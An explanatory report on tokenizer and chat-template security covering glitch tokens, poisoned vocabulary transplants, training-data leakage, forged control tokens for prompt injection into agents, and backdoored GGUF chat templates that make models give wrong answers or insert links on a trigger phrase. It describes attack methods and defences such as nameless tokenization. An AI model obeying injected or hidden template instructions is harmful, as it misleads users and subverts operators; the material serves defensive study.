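Land and Bartolo's ranking requires access to the weights. For hosted models, they could only guess which tokens were likely to cause problems and ask the model to repeat them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of these tokens. They either produced an unrelated word and then could not tell it apart from the original, or got stuck in a loop. One token in GPT-4o's newer vocabulary appeared to make the model end its answer. Wu and colleagues' *GlitchMiner* (2026) searches by behaviour instead, for tokens that leave the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

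### What newer vocabularies show

The problem persists in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested ten open-weight models by having them repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest failure rate, failing at least one task on 11.9 percent of its tokens, and the older Mistral-7B had the highest, at 19.5 percent. The two Gemma 4 models failed on 13.8 and 18.4 percent. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, the paper cites only individual reports from users.

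The new definition is much broader, so these shares do not show that vocabularies have become ten times worse since 2024. A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters, and between 15 and 29 percent of the failing tokens failed only the counting task. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and Llama-3.1-70B on 15,878, although both use the same vocabulary, so some failures reflect the model's ability.

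Many of the failures matter in ordinary use. In one example, the name of an icon library formed a single failing token, and the model described a game about building forts instead. When the user put a space in the name, the model described the library correctly. The researchers sampled 2,000 failing tokens for each of five models and tested them on three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7 percent of the tokens. An earlier study by the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), reports that glitch tokens can also weaken safeguards. The researchers informed nine providers.

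### Auditing and repairing a vocabulary

Under-trained tokens are accidents, and a vocabulary audit can catch them before release. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text identically for training the tokenizer, training the model and running it, and training the tokenizer on a sample that represents the model's training data. They then recommend checking for unreachable tokens, and looking for under-trained ones after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that developers too often reuse an existing tokenizer without such checks.

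The obvious repair for a model already in use can break other tokens. It consists of deleting the merge rule that creates a bad token, so that the tokenizer leaves its parts separate. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 40.7 percent of the failing tokens but broke 6.5 percent of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. The tokenizer needed some of the deleted tokens to build longer ones. Without them, it split "infrastructure", for example, into three tokens, and the model began to fail on it.

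GlitchPatch replaces failing tokens without changing the merge rules. For each failing token, it tests other ways of spelling the same string with normal tokens and stores the best one in a table. The server tokenizes text as usual, then swaps in the stored spelling wherever a listed token appears. This fixed 85.1 percent of failing tokens on average and left every other token unchanged. Building the table took up to about two hours on eight processors, and the operator has to rebuild it whenever the weights change.

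The repair uses non-canonical tokenization, which can weaken refusals, but in this case it seems to have helped. When Tang and colleagues inserted failing tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 23.4 percent to 6.1 percent after the repair.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, a format that uses one byte for a plain English letter and two to four for most other characters. The euro sign takes three bytes, and a tokenizer that merges bytes can make a token from just the first two. That token has no readable text by itself.

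In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that models can interpret incomplete tokens, which contain part of a character, only next to familiar neighbours. They paired incomplete tokens that would rarely meet in ordinary text, and the models often gave false answers about the resulting phrases. Llama 3.1 made 90 percent fewer of these errors when the same phrases were tokenized differently, so the characters themselves were not the main difficulty. Land and Bartolo's test skips incomplete tokens because it is hard to write a prompt around a token that cannot be written as text on its own, so an audit needs a separate test for them.

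Models can also write incomplete characters. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* (2025) proves that a byte-level tokenizer whose vocabulary is smaller than the full set of Unicode characters either cannot represent some text or allows invalid output. Invalid output may break programs that expect valid text. Converting an answer to text piece by piece can also give a different result from converting it whole, so software that displays answers as they arrive has to wait for all the bytes of a character before showing it.

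Some vocabularies lack certain bytes. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, describes three English-only tokenizers with this problem. The program that built them started with only the byte values in its sample, so the tokenizers cannot represent the others. StarCoder2 lacks one byte that valid text can contain, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text control token.

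### Moving a vocabulary to another model

Developers often combine existing open-weight models instead of training new ones. If the models have different vocabularies, a tool first has to copy tokens from one model, the donor, to the other, the base. Copying a token's text is easy, but the base also needs an embedding for the token, and it can't use the donor's embedding directly.

Common tools solve this with the tokens that both models share. They approximate the new token's donor embedding as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings for shared tokens, then apply the same weights to the base's embeddings:

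x_donor ≈ Σⱼ βⱼ dⱼ, so x_base = Σⱼ βⱼ bⱼ

Here dⱼ and bⱼ are the embeddings of shared token j in the donor and the base, and βⱼ is its weight. If "teapot" exists only in the donor and its embedding is roughly 0.6 times "tea" plus 0.5 times "pot", the tool builds the same mixture from the base's embeddings. The method assumes a mixture has a similar effect in both models.

In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that an attacker can exploit cases where this assumption fails. They added one token to a donor model, which almost never output it, but after the transplant the base model often did. The attacker changes nothing else in the donor and does not alter the base model or the transplant tool. As with a tampered chat template, the victim downloads the fault with a model that otherwise works normally.

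The main experiment tested all 20 ordered pairs of donor and base among five models with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each model answered 256 prompts from each of three collections (general instructions, reading questions and school mathematics), and the researchers measured the share of answers that contained the planted token. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the base's answers on one or more collections, while the donor wrote it in at most 5 percent of answers on every collection. In 13 pairs, it appeared in at least a fifth. The researchers also tested a larger set of 65 pairs, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

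Another test used one donor, Gemma-2-2B, against 13 base models from five families. The average share of answers with the planted token exceeded 99 percent on eight bases and 68 percent on ten. The donor's share never rose above 3 percent. But each base needed a token designed for it, so an attacker has to guess which models the victims will use.

The attacker chooses the token's text. In some pairs, the base model repeated the token endlessly and became useless, while in others it wrote readable answers with an insult or a hidden tag inserted. The study does not show that a planted token makes a model answer harmful requests.

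Testing the donor does not reveal the fault, and the automatic scanners the researchers tried were unreliable. Standard fine-tuning after the transplant suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning text. When the model continued encyclopedia articles, the token still appeared in more than 87 percent of outputs.

Developers should therefore test the combined model after the transplant by having it answer varied prompts and counting how often each imported token appears. Tokens that disrupt more answers are easier to catch. If a token appears in 20 percent of answers, the chance that 50 independent answers all lack it is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A token that appears only on unusual prompts could still go undetected. Liu and colleagues also suggest quarantining imported tokens until someone has checked them.

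### What a vocabulary reveals about its training data

Companies charge by the token, and many publish their tokenizers so that customers can check the count. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that publishing a tokenizer also exposes traces of the training data. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain a token that comes from one Reddit user's data.

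A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular dataset was part of the training data. Rare tokens provide the strongest evidence, for a reason that Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, set out with a simple model. A string t becomes a token if it occurs often enough:

n_rest(t) + m · n_D(t) ≥ θ

Here n_D(t) is the number of occurrences in the dataset, n_rest(t) is the number in all other training text, θ is the threshold, and m is 1 if the developer used the dataset and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dataset is a forum's text and the threshold is 100. A word that occurs a million times elsewhere becomes a token whether or not the developer used the forum, so its presence in the vocabulary isn't evidence of use. A private joke that occurs 90 times on the forum and 20 times elsewhere has a count of 110 with the forum's text and only 20 without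 it, so if the joke is a token, the developer probably used the forum. Real byte-pair encoding is more complicated, because tokens compete for a limited number of places.

Tong and colleagues tested the idea on 1.7 million web pages from 4,133 websites. They trained tokenizers on half of the sites and tried to work out which half. In their best method, they trained 96 comparison tokenizers, some with each site and some without it, and looked for distinctive tokens. Jain, Upman and Gowda used at most 20 comparison tokenizers and measured how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens.

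The table compares the two methods. AUC is the probability that a site from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show the share of training sites each method finds when allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of the others.

| Vocabulary size | AUC, 2025 method | AUC, 2026 method | Sites found, 2025 method | Sites found, 2026 method |
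|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 110,000 | 0.718 | 0.788 | 28.8% | 25.6% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 170,000 | 0.761 | 0.848 | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

The newer method ranks sites better at every vocabulary size, but it finds more sites at the strict error limit only in the two largest vocabularies. Larger vocabularies leak more because they have room for rarer strings. A test based on the order in which the tokenizer learned its merges did not help, scoring about 0.49, as the threshold model predicts.

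Both groups attacked tokenizers they had trained themselves, which let them check their answers. A real attack would be harder because outsiders rarely know how a company built its tokenizer. A match also proves only that the dataset was in the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data. GPT-J, for example, reused GPT-2's tokenizer, so its vocabulary reflects text that someone else chose.

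A developer can remove rare tokens before release, which should also remove some under-trained ones. In a 200,000-token vocabulary, deleting tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times lowered the 2025 method's AUC from 0.771 to 0.717 and reduced the tokenizer's efficiency by at most about 1 percent. But an attacker who knew about the deletion and adjusted the 2026 method still reached an AUC of 0.768. Only much heavier pruning, which removed about 115,000 tokens, lowered the best attack's AUC to about 0.59.

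The developer therefore has to decide what to publish before releasing the tokenizer. Keeping it private makes it harder for users to check their bills and protects the vocabulary only partly, because outsiders can sometimes reconstruct it by querying the system, as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes. Developers of open-weight models have less choice, since nobody can use the weights without the matching vocabulary. They can only control which text the tokenizer is trained on and which rare tokens stay in the vocabulary.

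## Can text inside a message pass for the markers that separate speakers?

Text inside a message can pass for the markers that separate speakers if the server's tokenizer converts it into control tokens, and the tokenizers of popular open-weight models do so by default. Someone who controls a web page or document can then end the turn that contains it and open a new one as the user or the developer. An operator can prevent this by changing how the server tokenizes messages, without retraining the model. The change does not stop all prompt injection, because models also follow hidden instructions that contain no control tokens.

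### One tokenizer for two jobs

A server's tokenizer has to produce control tokens when it encodes the template but should not produce them when it encodes the messages. In the template file, each control token is written as a string. Before a typical tokenizer applies any merges, it searches the text for these strings and replaces each one with the number of its control token. By then the template has joined all the messages into one text, so the tokenizer can't distinguish a string that came from the template from one that came from a stranger's web page.

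In Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, the marker that opens a turn is written with twelve characters. The tokenizer can encode them as a single control token or as six ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same text, so nobody can tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

Telephone companies once created a similar problem by sending voices and routing commands over the same line. *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) describes how John Draper blew a toy whistle from a cereal box into a phone around 1970. Its 2600-hertz tone matched one of the network's commands, which let him call anywhere in the world for free.

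Programmers have known about the flaw in tokenizers for years. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini came across it when a control token typed as ordinary text disrupted a chatbot. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The flaw has also caused ordinary software failures. In vLLM, text that spelled out the placeholders for images or videos could crash the server, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026). NixOS's security tracker entry, *vLLM*, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as affected.

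Forged markers matter for safety because developers train models to give speakers different degrees of authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models should put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from third parties. An instruction inside a tool result should have no authority, but forged markers can make it look like a message from the developer.

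### What a forged template adds to an injection

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forged markers help an attacker. They tested agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools, and hid instructions in the tool results. They wrote each instruction in two versions, one in plain text and one that imitated the model's chat template so that it seemed to come from the developer and the user.

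They used two sets of tests. InjecAgent gives the agent a single manipulated tool result and checks whether the agent calls the tool the attacker wants. AgentDojo runs whole tasks, such as booking travel or managing a bank account, and checks whether the agent reaches the attacker's goal. Averaged over six open-weight models, forging the template raised the share of successful attacks from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent and from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo.

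The models differed widely. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 57.3 percent for GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5 to 17.7 percent for Grok-2, whose template separates speakers with little more than plain words. The attacks also disrupted the user's tasks. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5 percent of the AgentDojo tasks under the plain injection but 35 percent under the forged template.

Chang and colleagues also tried seven templates from open-weight models on three hosted models whose own templates are secret. On AgentDojo, all seven raised the attack's success rate on Grok-3, five did so on GPT-4o, and two on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A marker from one model's template is usually not a control token for another model, so the marker's appearance probably accounts for much of this increase.

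The results did not show how much of a forged marker's effect comes from the control token and how much from the marker's appearance. In an appendix, the researchers rewrote the markers in look-alike characters, and the attack's success rate on the largest Qwen3 model fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent. But this changed both the text and the tokens, so the test could not separate their effects.

### The same text with and without control tokens

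In September 2026, Zhan, Song and colleagues, in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, put a forged system message into a tool result and encoded its markers either as control tokens or as ordinary text. The characters were identical in both cases, so only the tokens differed.

Encoding the markers as ordinary text makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and non-canonical tokenization has shown that different tokens for the same text can affect a model's behaviour. The researchers therefore added a control. They kept the control tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into more pieces, until both prompts had the same number of tokens. They then calculated

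Δ = S(control tokens kept) − S(markers as ordinary text)

where S is the share of 400 InjecAgent cases in which the agent called the attacker's tool. The table gives S for each encoding, and also for an injection that labels the speakers in plain words.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Control tokens kept | Markers as ordinary text | Plain-word labels | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
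| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

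On three of the four model families, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, the attacker would then have done better with plain-word labels. The extra tokens changed success by at most 1.7 points. The large gaps persisted when the researchers placed the extra tokens right next to a marker or drew new test cases. (Some differences are 0.1 off because of rounding.)

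The gap was smaller in complete AgentDojo tasks, at 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. Forged templates already succeed less often there, so an operator has less to gain.

### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Qwen3-8B treats a forged turn as a real one based on its text, even without the control tokens. Changing the case of one letter in each ordinary-text marker lowered the attack's score by 39.1 points on this model, but changed it by less than 10 points on the others.

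Qwen3-8B often seems to need its reasoning to treat ordinary-text markers as a new turn, whereas real control tokens work without it. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, the success rate of attacks with ordinary-text markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, while attacks with control tokens succeeded slightly more often. The gap between the two widened from about 8 to 50 percentage points.

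This also helps explain why Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that control tokens hardly mattered. When they split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues applied the same split and found that the attacker's success rate fell by 54 points when they counted completed tool calls. When they measured the probability instead, it also barely changed on Qwen3-8B, but it fell by 40 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

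The probability started so close to 100 percent that a change would hardly have been visible. In Zhan and colleagues' reproduction, the software also wrote the beginning of a tool call before measuring which tool the model would name, so the figure could not show whether the model would otherwise have called no tool.

A control token's effect comes from its embedding. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers changed only the embeddings at the forged markers. The attack still succeeded in 96.1 percent of cases when they substituted the embedding of a different control token, but in only 58.4 percent when they substituted the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker.

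Training seems to give the embedding this effect. Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly three models favoured the attacker's tool over the user's, before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to hold conversations. None of the three responded more to real control tokens than to ordinary-text markers before tuning, but all three did afterwards. In conversational training data, control tokens appear only where a turn really begins or ends, so a model gets no examples that would teach it to discount them.

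### The usual option and what it misses

Operators can already set many tokenizers to treat the written form of a control token as ordinary text. Hugging Face, whose software library is the most common for open-weight models, calls this option split_special_tokens. It has existed since August 2023 and is off by default.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site and tested the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could load safely. In all 256, text in a user message could produce a control token. Willison had suggested in 2024 that Hugging Face's function for filling in chat templates should prevent this, though he wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues found that control tokens could be forged through that function in 99.6 percent of the tokenizers.

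With the option on, 56.6 percent of the tokenizers remained forgeable. The option covers only tokens the model's developer has labelled "special" in the tokenizer's configuration, and many developers leave some control tokens unlabelled, most often the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Of the 59 Qwen tokenizers, 84.7 percent stayed forgeable, compared with 72.2 percent of DeepSeek's 18 and none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

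Zhan and colleagues found a similar result in their audit of 400 popular chat models, where the option left markers for tools or reasoning intact in 255. They then forged messages using only these markers, and on four models the control tokens added 9.4 to 19.9 points to attack success. These attacks were weaker than a forged system message, but the intact markers matter because agents receive most of their untrusted text through tool results.

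The software gives no error for the tokens it skips, so an operator who turns the option on may wrongly believe that the server is protected.

### Control tokens that no text can produce

Yang and colleagues propose separate encoders for the template and the messages. The message encoder is a copy of the normal tokenizer without the table that links written forms to control tokens. It applies the same merges to the same vocabulary, but it cannot turn a string into a control token.

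The software then needs another way to insert the template's markers. It first fills in the template with placeholders where the messages would go, so every marker must come from the template. It replaces these markers directly with their token numbers, and sends the remaining text and the messages to the restricted encoder. The researchers call the control tokens "nameless" because they have a number and an embedding but no string that stands for them.

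If E(t) is the set of token numbers that the encoder produces from a text t, and C is the set of control tokens, the method guarantees that

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

The restricted encoder cannot produce a control token from any string in a message, so it doesn't depend on anticipating what an attacker might write, as a filter does. In a test of 16,415 altered versions of the markers, 27.3 percent still produced a control token without a defence, compared with 5.1 percent with the usual option and none with the restricted encoder.

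The guarantee holds only if the ordinary merges cannot produce a control token either. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that Kimi-K2 keeps five of its tool markers in the basic vocabulary, so removing the table does not affect them. For such models, their encoder searches for the shortest way to spell the text without the forbidden tokens. One always exists because the vocabulary includes a token for every byte.

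*Control Tokens*, a guide from the French AI company Mistral that predates both studies, describes tokens that exist only as numbers, so users cannot type them. But this depends on the software that encodes the text. When Yang and colleagues ran Ministral-3-8B, one of Mistral's models, with standard tokenization, a forged user turn succeeded on every test item.

### What it costs ordinary users

Nameless tokenization changes nothing for messages that contain no markers. Yang and colleagues tokenized 296 harmless prompts with and without it on five models, and the token sequences were always identical. Zhan and colleagues' encoder also left unchanged all 545 harmless AgentDojo tool results they checked.

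The simpler alternative is to remove or alter anything that looks like a marker, but some users need that text. A developer might ask a model to explain a log file that contains the model's own template. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 such tasks, in which the model had to copy a passage exactly, name the first marker in it, count the markers or replace them.

| Treatment of markers in messages | Correct on ordinary tasks | Correct on tasks about markers |
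|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 89.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete them | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 89.0% | 23.0% |
| Rewrite them in look-alike characters | 88.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 88.9% | 59.9% |

Standard tokenization does badly because the model treats the markers as real boundaries, and copying one can require it to write the token that ends its own answer. The tasks are artificial, so they don't show how often real users would notice the difference. But the safest method also preserves the text best, so the operator does not have to give up usefulness for safety here.

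### When removing the control token helps

Yang and colleagues tested actual attacks, and their results at first seem to contradict those of Zhan and colleagues. Yang's team gave five models simple jobs, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and added an instruction to print a certain string instead. The system message described only the job. The table shows how often the string appeared in the models' answers.

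| Form of the injected instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For the forged user turn, the control tokens made a difference of only 7.1 points, while the appearance of the markers made a difference of 30.4 points (62.4 versus 92.8 percent). With a second, differently worded instruction, the control tokens made almost no difference on average.

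The success of forged tool results depended much more on the control tokens, though the average comes from two models that behaved very differently. Success fell from 66.2 to 14.5 percent on Qwen3.8-27B, while Ministral-3-8B almost never followed the forged result under either method.

The defence made forged system messages succeed more often on Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent, and on Gemma-4-31B and Ministral-3-8B, but less often on Qwen3.8-27B. Without working control tokens, the markers and the instruction stay in the user's message as ordinary text, and some models evidently followed the instruction more often there than in a separate system turn. An attacker free to choose would gain nothing from this, because under nameless tokenization a forged user turn succeeded more often than a forged system message on all five models.

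The control tokens mattered far more when Yang and colleagues added a warning to the system message that told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model, with the warning | Plain instruction | Forged turn, standard tokenization | Forged turn, nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
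| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but almost no forged turns. Adding nameless tokenization prevented many of the remaining attacks. For example, it cut the success rate of a forged tool result on Qwen3.8-27B from 53.4 to 0.7 percent. With the warning in place, the control tokens accounted for about 26 points of attack success, averaged over the five models. On gpt-oss-20b, neither the warning nor nameless tokenization helped. The published results with the warning do not include forged system messages, so it is unclear whether the defence would still backfire against them.

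Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its control tokens added 58 points in Zhan and colleagues' test of harmful actions. In Yang and colleagues' test, they added 0.3 points without a warning and 48 points with one. Because the model is the same, the difference comes from the situation.

A control token helps an attacker most when it gives text authority it would otherwise lack. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the forged markers turned part of a tool result into a system message. In Yang and colleagues' first test, the instruction was already in a user's message, where instructions normally appear, so a forged user turn added little authority. When the warning removed that authority, the forged turn restored it. Operators of agents are usually in the situation Zhan and colleagues tested, and careful operators of other applications are in the one with the warning.

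### Models also recognise speakers by their style

The appearance of text matters because models don't rely on markers alone to identify the speaker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a speaker's role largely from style, and that prompt injection succeeds when text sounds like a more trusted speaker.

To measure this, they placed the same passages of web text in different speakers' turns and trained probes on the models' internal activations. Since the wording was identical, the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

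In real conversations with four models, when text written by users appeared inside a tool's turn, the probes still assigned the user's role a probability of 76 to 88 percent. The probability for the tool's role never exceeded 20 percent, even though the genuine markers identified the text as a tool result.

The probe's reading also predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the instruction the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where the instruction scored lowest as user text on the probe, and 70 percent of the time in the group where it scored highest.

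This is a correlation, but a second experiment changed the style directly. The researchers inserted invented reasoning into messages, imitating the style each model uses for its own reasoning. The average success rate was 61 percent, but it fell to 10 percent when another model rephrased the same arguments without that style. Rephrasing may have changed more than style, but the drop is hard to explain if models identify their own reasoning only by its markers.

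Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between roles do not survive inside the model. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that this is too general, because on three model families the control tokens determined whether an attack usually worked or usually failed. Ye and colleagues probed none of those three families. They did probe a Qwen3 model, and Qwen3-8B is the model on which Zhan and colleagues also found that the text mattered most. How much a model relies on style therefore seems to vary by family.

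### What the tokenizer cannot settle

If the model's vocabulary meets the condition above, an operator who encodes messages separately can be certain that the model receives control tokens only where the template put them. This holds however capable the attacker is, as long as they can supply only text. It does not hold if callers can send token numbers directly.

The operator cannot be sure that the model will ignore an instruction in a message. Plain-text injections worked equally often with and without nameless tokenization, and Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker who adapts to the defence can regain much of the success rate it had removed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering. That description fits the remaining attacks, in which the attacker writes persuasive text or imitates a trusted source instead of forging a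 boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defence inside a standard language model can guarantee protection against these cases. A word has the same embedding whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Anyone who tries to tell trusted from untrusted text by its representation in the model will therefore make mistakes. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

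P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, for example, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 1 percent of the time.

The overlap is certain for the embeddings that enter the model, but the paper only assumes it for later layers, where a word's representation also depends on its context. A model could in principle learn to keep the two kinds apart in those layers. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect training alone to guarantee this separation, but it does not show how often a well-trained model would fail.

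Training can protect a model well. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with ASIDE, a published method that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. None of their attacks succeeded on more than 0.3 percent of items, with or without nameless tokenization. But the model answered only 74.7 percent of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86.1 percent for a version without ASIDE. Another method, instructional segment embedding, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point but gave weaker protection. With that method, nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0 to 2.0 percent but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6 to 63.2 percent.

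Newer proposals also try to build the source of a text into the model's computation. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) labels each token with its source and uses the label to limit how strongly text from one source can influence text from another. *LTBD* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only the embeddings of four tokens that mark where trusted and untrusted text begin and end. Both approaches help only if an attacker cannot forge the labels or tokens, so they still depend on the server to assign them correctly.

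Pant and colleagues' argument does not apply to defences outside the model. A separate program can decide whether to allow a tool call, using rules that the injected text cannot change. It could refuse to send a file to any address the user has not approved, even if the model treats the request as the user's. This protects only the actions that the rules cover, so injected text could still lead the model to give the user a false summary of a web page.

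## What if the chat template has been tampered with?

A tampered chat template can add hidden instructions to a model's prompt, and the model follows them as if the operator had written them. The weights stay the same, and the model behaves normally until a message contains a phrase the attacker chose. A malicious template could also run the attacker's code on some servers. A software update stops templates from running code but not from adding hidden instructions, so operators have to check what a template contains and who wrote it.

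### A program packed with the weights

Developers write most templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions, loops and functions for handling text. A template needs these features to go through the messages, add descriptions of any tools and switch reasoning on or off. The server runs the template as a program every time it prepares a prompt.

Many open-weight models come as a single file in a format called GGUF. The file contains a short header, then settings that include the tokenizer and the chat template, and then the weights. Software that loads the file normally uses the template in it. Anyone can use ordinary editing tools to replace the template without changing the rest of the file.

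Volunteers often make these files. A developer typically releases the weights at full precision, and volunteers compress them to fit on ordinary computers and upload the result. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. The files were spread over about 180,000 repositories and contained 3,130 different chat templates. The files carry no signature or record of who changed what, so users often judge a file by its number of downloads.

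### How a hidden instruction reaches the model

Ariel Fogel of the security firm Pillar Security described the attack in July 2025, in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. That first demonstration used one model, and the 2026 study extends it to eighteen. The attacker in the study takes a legitimate GGUF file, changes its template and uploads the copy, but has no access to the model's training or to the victim's server. The victim is a developer or company that downloads the copy and assumes the template is the original.

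The tampered template searches the user's latest message for a certain phrase. If it finds the phrase, it adds the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's system message. Otherwise, it writes the same prompt as the original template would. The attacker picks a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type, so the attacker never has to contact the server. Security researchers call a hidden behaviour with a trigger a backdoor. Earlier backdoors in language models mostly required the attacker to alter the weights or the training data.

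The instruction therefore has the authority of a system message, and the attacker doesn't need to forge any markers because the template inserts the real ones. Encoding messages separately from the template doesn't help, since the server still treats everything the template writes as trusted.

### Wrong answers on cue

In the main experiment, the hidden instruction told models to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 questions with both the original and the tampered template, and with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase itself.

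Average accuracy was 89.6 percent with the original template and no trigger phrase, and 14.8 percent with the tampered template and the trigger phrase. The phrase alone or the tampered template alone changed accuracy by an average of at most 1.7 percentage points. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Original template, no trigger | Tampered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
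| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |

The wrong answers were fluent and believable. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia. A user who doesn't already know the answer would have no reason to be suspicious.

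Within each of these families, the larger models gave fewer correct answers once triggered, and Llama-3.1-70B got one question in 500 right. Fogel and colleagues argue that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Knowledge may also play a part, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. But in a second experiment, the template made models insert a web address into their answers, which required no such knowledge. The success rate among the Llama models still rose with size, from 39 percent at one billion weights to 100 percent at 70 billion. Across all eighteen models, this attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time on average when the address was visible, and no model gave the address without the trigger.

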